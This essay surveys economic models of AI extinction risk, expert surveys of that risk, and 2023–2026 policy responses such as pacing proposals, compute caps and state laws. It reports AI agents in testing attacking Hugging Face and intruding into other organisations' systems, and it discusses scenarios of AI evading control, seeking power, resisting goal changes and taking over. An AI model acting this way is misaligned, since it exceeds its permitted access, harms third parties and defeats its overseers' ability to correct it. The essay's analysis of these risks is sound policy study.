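Jones invented his first figures of 1% and 2% a year to illustrate a method that SIEPR says grew out of back-of-the-envelope arithmetic. By 2025 he was citing a survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

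Gan took his main inputs, including the 75% risk over 18 months, from a single worked example that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. He treats them as scenario inputs, not estimates. The length of the period alone is very uncertain. In the project's forecasts, the median time for this stretch of development ranges from 9 to 18 months, but the 90th percentile ranges from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

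The assumed probability also affects Gan's explanation of why labs race. In his main case, the gap in risk between a race and a common rule shrinks by 91% when the commercial prize is removed first. That figure falls to 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, to 35% if it is 15%, and to zero if it is about 12%. At about 12%, impatience and each lab's disregard for the danger to the others are enough to produce the assumed speed. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% or 10% therefore can't use this calibration to argue that the prize drives the race.

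Pinter got his figures by asking language models, and he acknowledges that he could not verify their exact versions or settings. He asked about software firms, but a larger exercise on existential risk suggests a problem with the method, because the models' answers varied much less than those of human researchers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models one of Grace and colleagues' questions. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. The middle 90% of the human researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%.

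The models' agreement is weak evidence that 10% is right. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what people have written, including the published surveys. An economist who took a hazard rate from these models might partly be using Grace and colleagues' survey again without realising it. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher answers, with the estimate for a typical model rising from 7% at the lowest prices to 13% at the highest. Kauk can't tell whether this reflects better judgement or differences in training.

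*Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a model of share prices, reports results for a grid of probabilities instead of choosing a single figure. The grid varies the annual chance of a singularity, a sudden transformation of the economy by AI, and the chance that a singularity causes extinction. If the annual chance of a singularity is 0.1%, raising the chance that it causes extinction from 0% to 20% lowers the price of AI shares only from 10.4 to 10.2 times their dividends. Readers can look up the result for the probabilities they believe, but the grid doesn't show which probabilities are most plausible.

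### Whom the surveys asked

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. They asked a random subset of 1,321 for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% and the mean 16%. All participants also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, with extinction as the example of the worst. The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was 9%.

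A separate group of 661 researchers considered a narrower event, extinction or disempowerment because people could not control AI systems. This can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, yet 51% of the group gave it a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% of those who considered the broader event. The difference may be due to chance. Wording affected the predicted dates even more. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every occupation instead, they put the date at 2116.

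Grace and colleagues caution that these experts specialise in AI research, not forecasting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI, so nobody can check how well calibrated their forecasts are.

Other surveys chose their participants differently:

- The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting, questioned "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and experts on AI and other risks in 2022. Its newer panel includes computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026.
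- *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard.
- For the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), researchers questioned policymakers, military planners and technical experts.

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5% |
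| Kauk, 2026 | Language models | The same | Median 10% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Audience at Harvard, before the event | Nearly the same | Median between 40% and 60% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | AI experts | The same | Median 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Expert panel | By 2100, an AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
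| Institute for Security and Technology, 2026 | National security professionals | AI catastrophe kills at least 10 million people | 40% gave it at least a 5% chance |

The Harvard median is more than a hundred times the superforecasters' figure, probably in large part because of who took part. People who already worry about extinction are more likely to spend an evening hearing about it. The groups were also estimating the likelihood of different events. Ten million people are about 0.1% of the world's population, so the security professionals were considering a far smaller disaster than extinction. An AI that took permanent control without killing anybody would count as a catastrophe for Grace and colleagues but not for the 2026 panel.

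To convert a probability into a hazard rate, a modeller also needs to know the period it covers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more useful here because its 272 experts from 37 countries estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be over five years. To qualify, they needed at least two years' experience in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions. These criteria select for knowledge, but they also favour people who work on the dangers of AI.

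### The same rule with different hazards

Jones's condition for switching the AI on shows how much the choice of figure matters. Because a year of life is worth about six years of consumption today, the growth rate must be at least six times the hazard rate:

g ≥ 6δ

If the hazard rate δ is constant and the probability of catastrophe over T years is P, then δ = −ln(1 − P)/T. A 75% chance over 18 months gives δ = (ln 4)/1.5, or about 0.92 a year.

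| Source of the figure | Risk | Hazard rate per year | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, if the risk is spread over 100 years | 5% | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| 2026 expert panel, rapid AI progress | 10% by 2100 | 0.14% | 0.9% |
| Jones's lower illustration | 1% a year | 1% | 6% |
| AI researchers, if the risk is spread over 5 years | 5% | 1.03% | 6.2% |
| The same 1%, but every month | 1% a month | 12% | 72% |
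| Gan's lower case | 25% over 18 months | 19% | 115% |
| Gan's main case | 75% over 18 months | 92% | 550% |

(These are continuous growth rates. At 72%, for example, consumption roughly doubles in a year.)

The researchers' 5% estimate appears twice because the question they answered set no time limit. Depending on when the danger comes, that estimate could justify switching the AI on for almost any growth, or only for growth three times the American average.

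The form of the utility function matters much less here, because γ affects how long to run the AI but not whether to start. The hazards in the table differ by a factor of about 1,800.

Values make more difference in models that look for the largest acceptable one-off risk. Growiec and Prettner's limit can be as low as 0.28% and Bostrom's as high as 97%, mainly because they disagree about the value of life and whether to count longer lives as a benefit. Deciding whether to go ahead also requires an estimate of the actual risk to compare with the limit.

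An average hazard can also obscure when the danger is greatest. Gan assumes that three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last 3 of the 18 months, when AI improves fastest. The chance of catastrophe is then 29% over the first 15 months and, if none has occurred by then, 65% over the last three. Jones's rule would require growth of about 170% a year in the first period and 2,500% in the second. If people could stop in time, the best plan might be to use the earlier systems and never build the later ones.

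### How much growth to expect

The other half of Jones's condition is the growth rate. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and its academic partners, is relevant to this half. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues collected forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026 from economists, staff of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the American public. They found economists through publications, conferences and leading departments, and sampled company staff from firms that develop or apply the most advanced models. They contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 69 economists, 27 company staff and 25 policy researchers. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour.

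Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. They also forecast the American economy, overall and under each scenario.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 | Growth in GDP around 2050, overall | The same, if progress is rapid |
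|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 62% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 59% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The probabilities are averages and the growth rates are medians. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. They expected this scenario to lower the share of adults who work or look for work from 62% to 55% by 2050, but thought slow adoption, shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population would hold back growth.

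These forecasts are far below the 10% growth that Jones assumed in his model of extinction, and the 30% in Growiec and Prettner's. At 3.5%, Jones's rule allows a hazard of at most 0.58% a year. If the economy would have grown at 2.5% anyway, only the extra percentage point counts as a benefit, and the limit falls to 0.17% or less. Jones has also become more cautious about growth. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, argues that the tasks machines can't yet do will hold back the whole economy for decades. If AI eventually automates nearly all of them, growth might exceed 5% a year. At exactly 5%, the 1% hazard he once used as an illustration would be too high to justify starting under his rule.

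People who expect little growth from AI may also expect little danger, since both depend on how capable and widely used AI becomes. Combining the economists' growth rate with the AI Futures Project's hazard therefore gives a result that shouldn't be treated as anyone's actual view.

### Capabilities or effects

Karger and colleagues also tested whether experts disagree mainly about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that the main disagreement was about capabilities. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, the variance breaks down as follows:

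- About 84% is uncertainty within each economist's own forecast.
- 16.1% is disagreement about growth within a given scenario.
- 0.3% is disagreement about how likely the scenarios are.

About 98% of the disagreement between economists concerns effects. The pattern is similar for other outcomes. For labour force participation in 2050, disagreement about effects accounts for 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about capabilities for 0.2%.

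This probably exaggerates the contrast. The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so when one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the difference counts as a disagreement about effects. The correction should be small, because the median economist expected growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, which suggests moving only one or two of the 16 percentage points. Karger and colleagues acknowledge another problem, that two people who choose the rapid scenario may imagine quite different machines.

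The result may not carry over to catastrophe, where the pace of progress seems to matter more. On the 2026 panel, experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow. Participants with differing views thought faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before a very large one happened.

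Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mostly about forecasts and about cause and effect, and rarely about current facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are an unusual sample of experts, but the finding suggests a weakness in the growth models, which are most detailed about how much people value survival and take the disputed causes of disaster as given.

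### Professions, employers and funders

Economists and computer scientists may also attend to different dangers because of their training. In September 2026, after current and former Anthropic employees warned publicly of extinction, Duncan Weldon wrote the column *AI Risks* (Clark Center Forum, 2026) for the Clark Center, which polls leading economists. He sets extinction aside in a few sentences and turns to overvalued shares, the concentration of investment in a few companies, and circular financing. He notes that cynics can see why AI companies might exaggerate the power of their technology before selling shares to the public. One column in a series about markets can't show what economists in general believe, and some economists in Karger and colleagues' study did mention existential risk when explaining their forecasts.

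According to the author note in the Chinese translation, Anthropic approached Jones after his article had reached the proof stage, and he went on leave from Stanford and the National Bureau of Economic Research on 30 June 2026 to work for the company as a paid employee. His models of extinction risk and safety spending came earlier, so this job can't have influenced them, but it is relevant to judging what he writes next.

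The same standard applies to those who model or forecast the behaviour of AI systems. Christiano worked at OpenAI when he described how AI might gradually escape human control. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, also used to work at OpenAI, and his organisation accepts donations. Carlsmith wrote his estimate for Open Philanthropy, which also paid for Karger and colleagues' study. Two of the researchers who modelled a moratorium work at the Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey of national security professionals.

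These ties could bias people towards higher or lower estimates of the risk. An AI company may gain if the public thinks its products are safe, or if investors think they are powerful enough to be dangerous. An organisation that raises money to prevent a catastrophe has a reason to think one is likely, though its staff may have joined because they already thought so.

Such ties matter most when readers can't check a number for themselves. Anyone can check that Jones's rule follows from his assumptions, whoever employs him, but there is no similar way to check the AI Futures Project's 75%. That figure does more than any of Gan's equations to make the race in his model so dangerous.

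## Which ideas reached public policy, 2023 to 2026

Quotations, citations, testimony, and people who worked on both the research and the policy are better evidence that an idea reached public policy than similarity alone, since a law can resemble a theorem its drafters never read. By this standard, governments took up the computer scientists' idea that an AI system could escape human control, and AI companies took up the idea that no developer can easily slow down alone. There is little sign that anyone in government has used the economists' calculations of how much risk to accept.

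### A system that escapes control

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement. As Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) recounts, hundreds of prominent people agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement doesn't explain why AI would kill anyone, but political leaders soon quoted it. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, did so in a speech that September, and Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, did so in October, a week before he hosted the first international summit on AI safety.

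That summit led to the International AI Safety Report, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the statement. The February 2026 edition covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can't regain control, or can do so only at extreme cost. It found that experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and that AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause it. Five months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face.

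Two senior advisers to the January 2025 International AI Safety Report had worked on models of the kind described here. Stuart Russell co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, and Daron Acemoglu had worked with Todd Lensman to model the gradual adoption of dangerous technologies. Their role gave them a chance to contribute their ideas, but it doesn't show that either model changed the report.

Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess several risks, including people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The drafters listed "resistance to goal modification" and "power-seeking behaviour" among the possible causes. Omohundro had predicted that AI systems would resist changes to their goals, and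 Turner's theorems were about power-seeking. But many AI researchers were using both phrases by 2025, so the wording can't show that the drafters relied on Omohundro or Turner.

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 covered models that might permit "the evasion of human control or oversight". President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but California adopted SB 53 that September. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of several listed acts, such as the model giving expert help with a biological weapon or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

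California's SB 53 has its origins in an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 follows many of their recommendations. New York's legislators approved the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that borrowed from SB 53 and brought the act's definitions close to California's.

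These laws cover much smaller disasters than the models do. The billion dollars in damage they specify is a thousandth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. But they require the harm to come from a single incident, so they would not cover the gradual failure Christiano described, in which people lose influence over many years without any one disaster. The laws also set no acceptable probability of catastrophe. Large developers choose and publish their own thresholds, so they decide how much risk to accept, which is the question Jones asked.

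None of these definitions refers to a theorem or an economic model, and lawmakers could conclude without one that a system nobody can switch off might be dangerous.

### Nobody wants to slow down alone

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI companies might soon automate their own research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, but they didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

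The race models describe the same difficulty. Every developer might prefer that all of them take care, but loses by taking care alone. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge matters when a firm will slow down only if it expects its rival to do the same, as in one region of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

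Anca Dragan, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game* and is now a vice president at Google, also signed. But the model in that paper has no rival developers, so it can't be the source of the argument about competition. People who work at these companies could have learned about competitive pressure from their jobs.

The clearest documented influence is that of AI company heads on researchers. Fudenberg and Koh studied pacing after the heads of AI companies had endorsed it, and Gan cites one of those heads, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for the objection that a lab that slows down may lose its commercial lead.

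Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the employees' request into a plan. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that a more capable group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
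- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators would also provide the monitoring that the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need. He acknowledged that some kinds of agreement between companies raise legal problems and would need government support. He argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

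In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers can change the probability. The same objection applies to treating the hazard rate as exogenous. The essay is no evidence that Jones, who had joined Anthropic that summer, influenced Amodei, because Amodei was recalling how people talked about AI years earlier, before Jones wrote about its dangers.

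Amodei also described how competition for staff can encourage safety, which the race models mostly leave out. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. In the earlier example of two firms, each earns 3 if both take care and 1 if both hurry, while a firm that hurries alone earns 4 and its careful rival 0. If taking care also attracts staff and customers worth 2, a firm that takes care earns 5 instead of 4 against a careful rival, and 2 instead of 1 against a hurried one, so both take care. If the reward were worth less than 1, both would still hurry. Amodei's account is evidence that the reward exists, but not that it is large enough to make firms take care.

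The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the first theorems about resource-seeking, wants governments to go much further. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a ban on training runs of more than 10^24 operations and would monitor those above 10^22. They call the developers' situation a "collective action problem". Their opening argument comes from a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and Soares also co-wrote the theorems. The agreement is one of the few policy proposals with a direct link to the theorems, but no government has adopted it.

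### An accord without a speed limit

President Trump and six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that it leaves room for federal legislation. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*: press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

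Amodei regards the accord as a call for steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The companies accepted part of the monitoring that a common limit on the speed of development would need, but the accord contains no such limit and no penalties, so Gan's model implied that it would not slow the race.

Outsiders cannot trace the ideas behind the federal framework for reviewing frontier models. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), campaigners asked Trump to publish it. An executive order had called for the framework in June, but it was still confidential in September.

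### Four ways to set the pace

"No one knows what that means," Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, wrote of pacing. The AI Futures Project had tried to make it concrete. A week after the employees' statement, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, quoted its request and offered four options:

| Option | Example | What inspectors would have to establish |
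|---|---|---|
| Pause improvements to frontier models | All computing power goes to serving customers | That no company is developing better models |
| Set minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research | How each company uses its chips |
| Limit the models that may automate AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Which models do the research |
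| Set a maximum risk | Less than 1% existential risk a month | How dangerous each company's work is |

They suggested starting with the simplest option and moving towards the harder ones, choosing only one of the middle two. Under the second option, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results of their safety research. Auditors then wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used this computing power to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its rivals. Gan later found that publishing every discovery about capabilities at once would remove the incentive to race.

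Lifland and colleagues thought setting a maximum level of risk was the best option in principle. A company could then adopt a safer method even if it were ten times less efficient, and could move faster whenever it had strong evidence of safety. But a risk of 1% a month adds up to about 17% over 18 months, or about 42% if each of three companies could create that much risk separately.

By November the AI Futures Project was focusing on computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed that independent auditors verify how companies use their chips. In their example, a company devotes 64% of its computing power to improving capabilities. They estimated that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They thought this delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, but intended it to give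 governments time to agree on something more durable.

Amodei's November essay proposed a "speed limit". After finishing a much more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The name resembles the title of Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits*, and in both proposals a regulator can adjust the rule. However, their cap limits how far a firm scales up a technology, while Amodei's rule delays its use of a new model for research. There is no evidence that he took the idea from them, and the AI Futures Project had suggested a similar delay in August.

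Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the waiting period but wanted a longer one. He reported these median estimates of how much each measure would achieve:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, for all companies | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
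| Anthropic's experimental wait of 14 days, if it continued throughout | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

Anthropic had also postponed a large training run by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delayed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continued, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low.

Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei was about how much time people need to reduce the risks. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and opposes a pause. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slower AI progress, far more than America's lead over China allows. He would stop AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement.

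### Choosing what to limit

OpenAI proposed limiting capability itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely fragments. Pachocki also called for shared safety measures, linking to Amodei's September essay.

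OpenAI measures perplexity on private code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.1. Pachocki, the chief scientist, proposed that labs not pass a first limit until they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

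Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's perplexity figures in reply but doubted that they would work as a limit. Each company uses its own code for the test, so the results aren't comparable. Perplexity also reflects only the first stage of training. If companies limited that stage, Kaplan argued, they would do more reinforcement learning afterwards, which might be more dangerous. He gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have about the same perplexity but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index.

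In Kaplan's objection, companies would move effort away from whatever the agreement restricts, just as Holmström and Milgrom's teacher moves effort to whatever the school rewards. There is no sign that Kaplan got the argument from Holmström and Milgrom, but their work adds a reason to take it seriously, because reinforcement learning is where a badly chosen reward causes harm.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures lets competitors judge OpenAI's progress more accurately, which could make a close race more dangerous, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Kaplan also favours placing outside evaluators inside the companies.

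### What became of the economists' instruments

Economists would usually begin by comparing costs and benefits, and American federal agencies normally have to estimate both before they issue a major regulation. This requirement didn't apply to the Accord, which is voluntary, or to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are state laws.

As a rough calculation, if a waiting period delayed advanced AI by two months, and such AI would add five percentage points to annual growth, consumption would be about 0.8% lower in every later year than it would otherwise have been. With Jones's value of life and γ = 1, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least about 0.14 percentage points. If AI would also extend lives by centuries, as Bostrom supposes, the delay has to lower the probability by roughly 0.4 points more, because each person has about that chance of dying during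 the wait on his assumptions.

Scher and colleagues avoid such comparisons. They consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that nuclear regulators take strict precautions against events hundreds of times less likely. The planner in Jones's model might accept a 10% chance in exchange for much longer lives. Andrew Leigh applied economic reasoning to extinction in a lecture that the Australian Treasury published, but the lecture was not government policy.

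Liability is the usual remedy when one party's carelessness harms others. Suppose that launching a model a month early is worth $700 million to a company and creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that costs other people $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, so a company that had to pay for all the damage would wait. But a company worth $500 billion could pay only half, so its expected loss would be $500 million and it would launch. Compulsory insurance has a similar problem, since an insurer that covered the whole loss would need $1 trillion. Neither works for extinction, because nobody would be left to claim.

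Lawmakers have done little to extend liability to catastrophes. SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its rules, such as those on publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, but not for causing a disaster. The European Commission proposed a law in 2022 to help people harmed by AI sue, then dropped it in 2025. Victims can still bring ordinary claims for negligence or defective products.

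No government has adopted a tax on computing capacity of the kind Pinter analysed. SB 1047 came closest to putting a price on computing power. For some violations that caused harm, it would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the first fine could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum in SB 53. These fines would have applied only after harm occurred, whereas a tax would have applied to careful developers too.

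The main proposals for pacing AI development limit the use of computing power instead of taxing it. Weitzman, the economist who later wrote about catastrophic climate change, compared the two approaches in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator that wanted companies to use only 15% of their computing power for capability research could charge for that use, but it would have to know how much each company gains from speed. If the charge were too low, companies would pay it and keep racing. A cap fixes the amount but leaves the cost uncertain. Weitzman found that a cap is better when the harm from each extra unit rises more steeply than the cost of avoiding it. That condition seems to hold in a race towards dangerous AI, but the AI Futures Project based its argument mainly on what auditors could check.

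Jones's safety budget, a share of GDP, has no counterpart in law. Proposals for safety spending usually call for a share of companies' resources. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio and colleagues called on companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethics. Russell, Dragan and Gillian Hadfield, who had all worked on the agency models, were co-authors. The AI Futures Project proposes 25% of computing power. Neither share comes from Jones's calculation, and both would apply only to organisations that develop or fund AI, whereas Jones asked how much society as a whole should give up.

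### China, incumbents and present harms

The American government has often treated faster AI development as a security policy. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* describes a 2025 strategy that made winning the AI race a national security and economic imperative. If China will keep developing AI whatever America does, an American slowdown may only change who builds dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues, who want a worldwide halt, estimate that America could pause for only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

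In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) replied that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. America could therefore give up some of its lead to work on safety, then keep up with China using only a fraction of its chips. If China put half its computing power into research and one American lab matched that amount, America would have 17 times as much as China left for other uses. If three American labs each matched it, America would have 15 times as much left.

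A slowdown could also give American companies time to protect their models from theft. Lifland and colleagues add that Chinese developers learn from American models and steal American methods, so slower progress in America would slow Chinese progress too.

This is a good answer to the claim that any restraint means defeat, but it depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips from China. It is also weaker if the first country to reach some level of AI wins everything, as in Tan's model, because having more chips for ordinary work wouldn't make up for arriving second.

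Critics also objected that warnings of catastrophe protect the companies that make them. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) wrote that "frontier" sounds like statesmanship and "functions like a moat". Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. He asked why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

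The race models give this objection some support. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that having fewer firms can make AI safer, and that all the firms may gain if they slow down together. An established company could use either result to argue for rules that keep newcomers out. The models also mostly leave out what customers lose when competition weakens. The danger could still be real, and a rule that is profitable for a company can also protect the public. But the companies' stake in the rules is a reason for someone else to set the limits and check them.

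Lennard (2026) objected in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of extinction lets companies avoid responsibility for harm they already cause. The executives' warnings in September came as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Brookings had argued in 2025 that policymakers should deal with more urgent harms first, and had approved of their move away from existential risk at that year's summit in Paris.

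Part of the Brookings case is out of date. It relied on the claim that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research, but in September 2026 Amodei wrote that progress had been much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Lennard's objection doesn't depend on how capable AI is. Most of the economic models leave out the harms she has in mind, so a policy based only on those models would too.

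But the two concerns overlap when systems get out of control on a small scale. Parrack lists intrusions by OpenAI's agents into a Medicare statistics portal and a state parks app in Australia, and reports that the company notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Rules for monitoring agents and reporting incidents could help those organisations now and give warning of something worse. They would not address pollution from data centres or the use of AI in schools.
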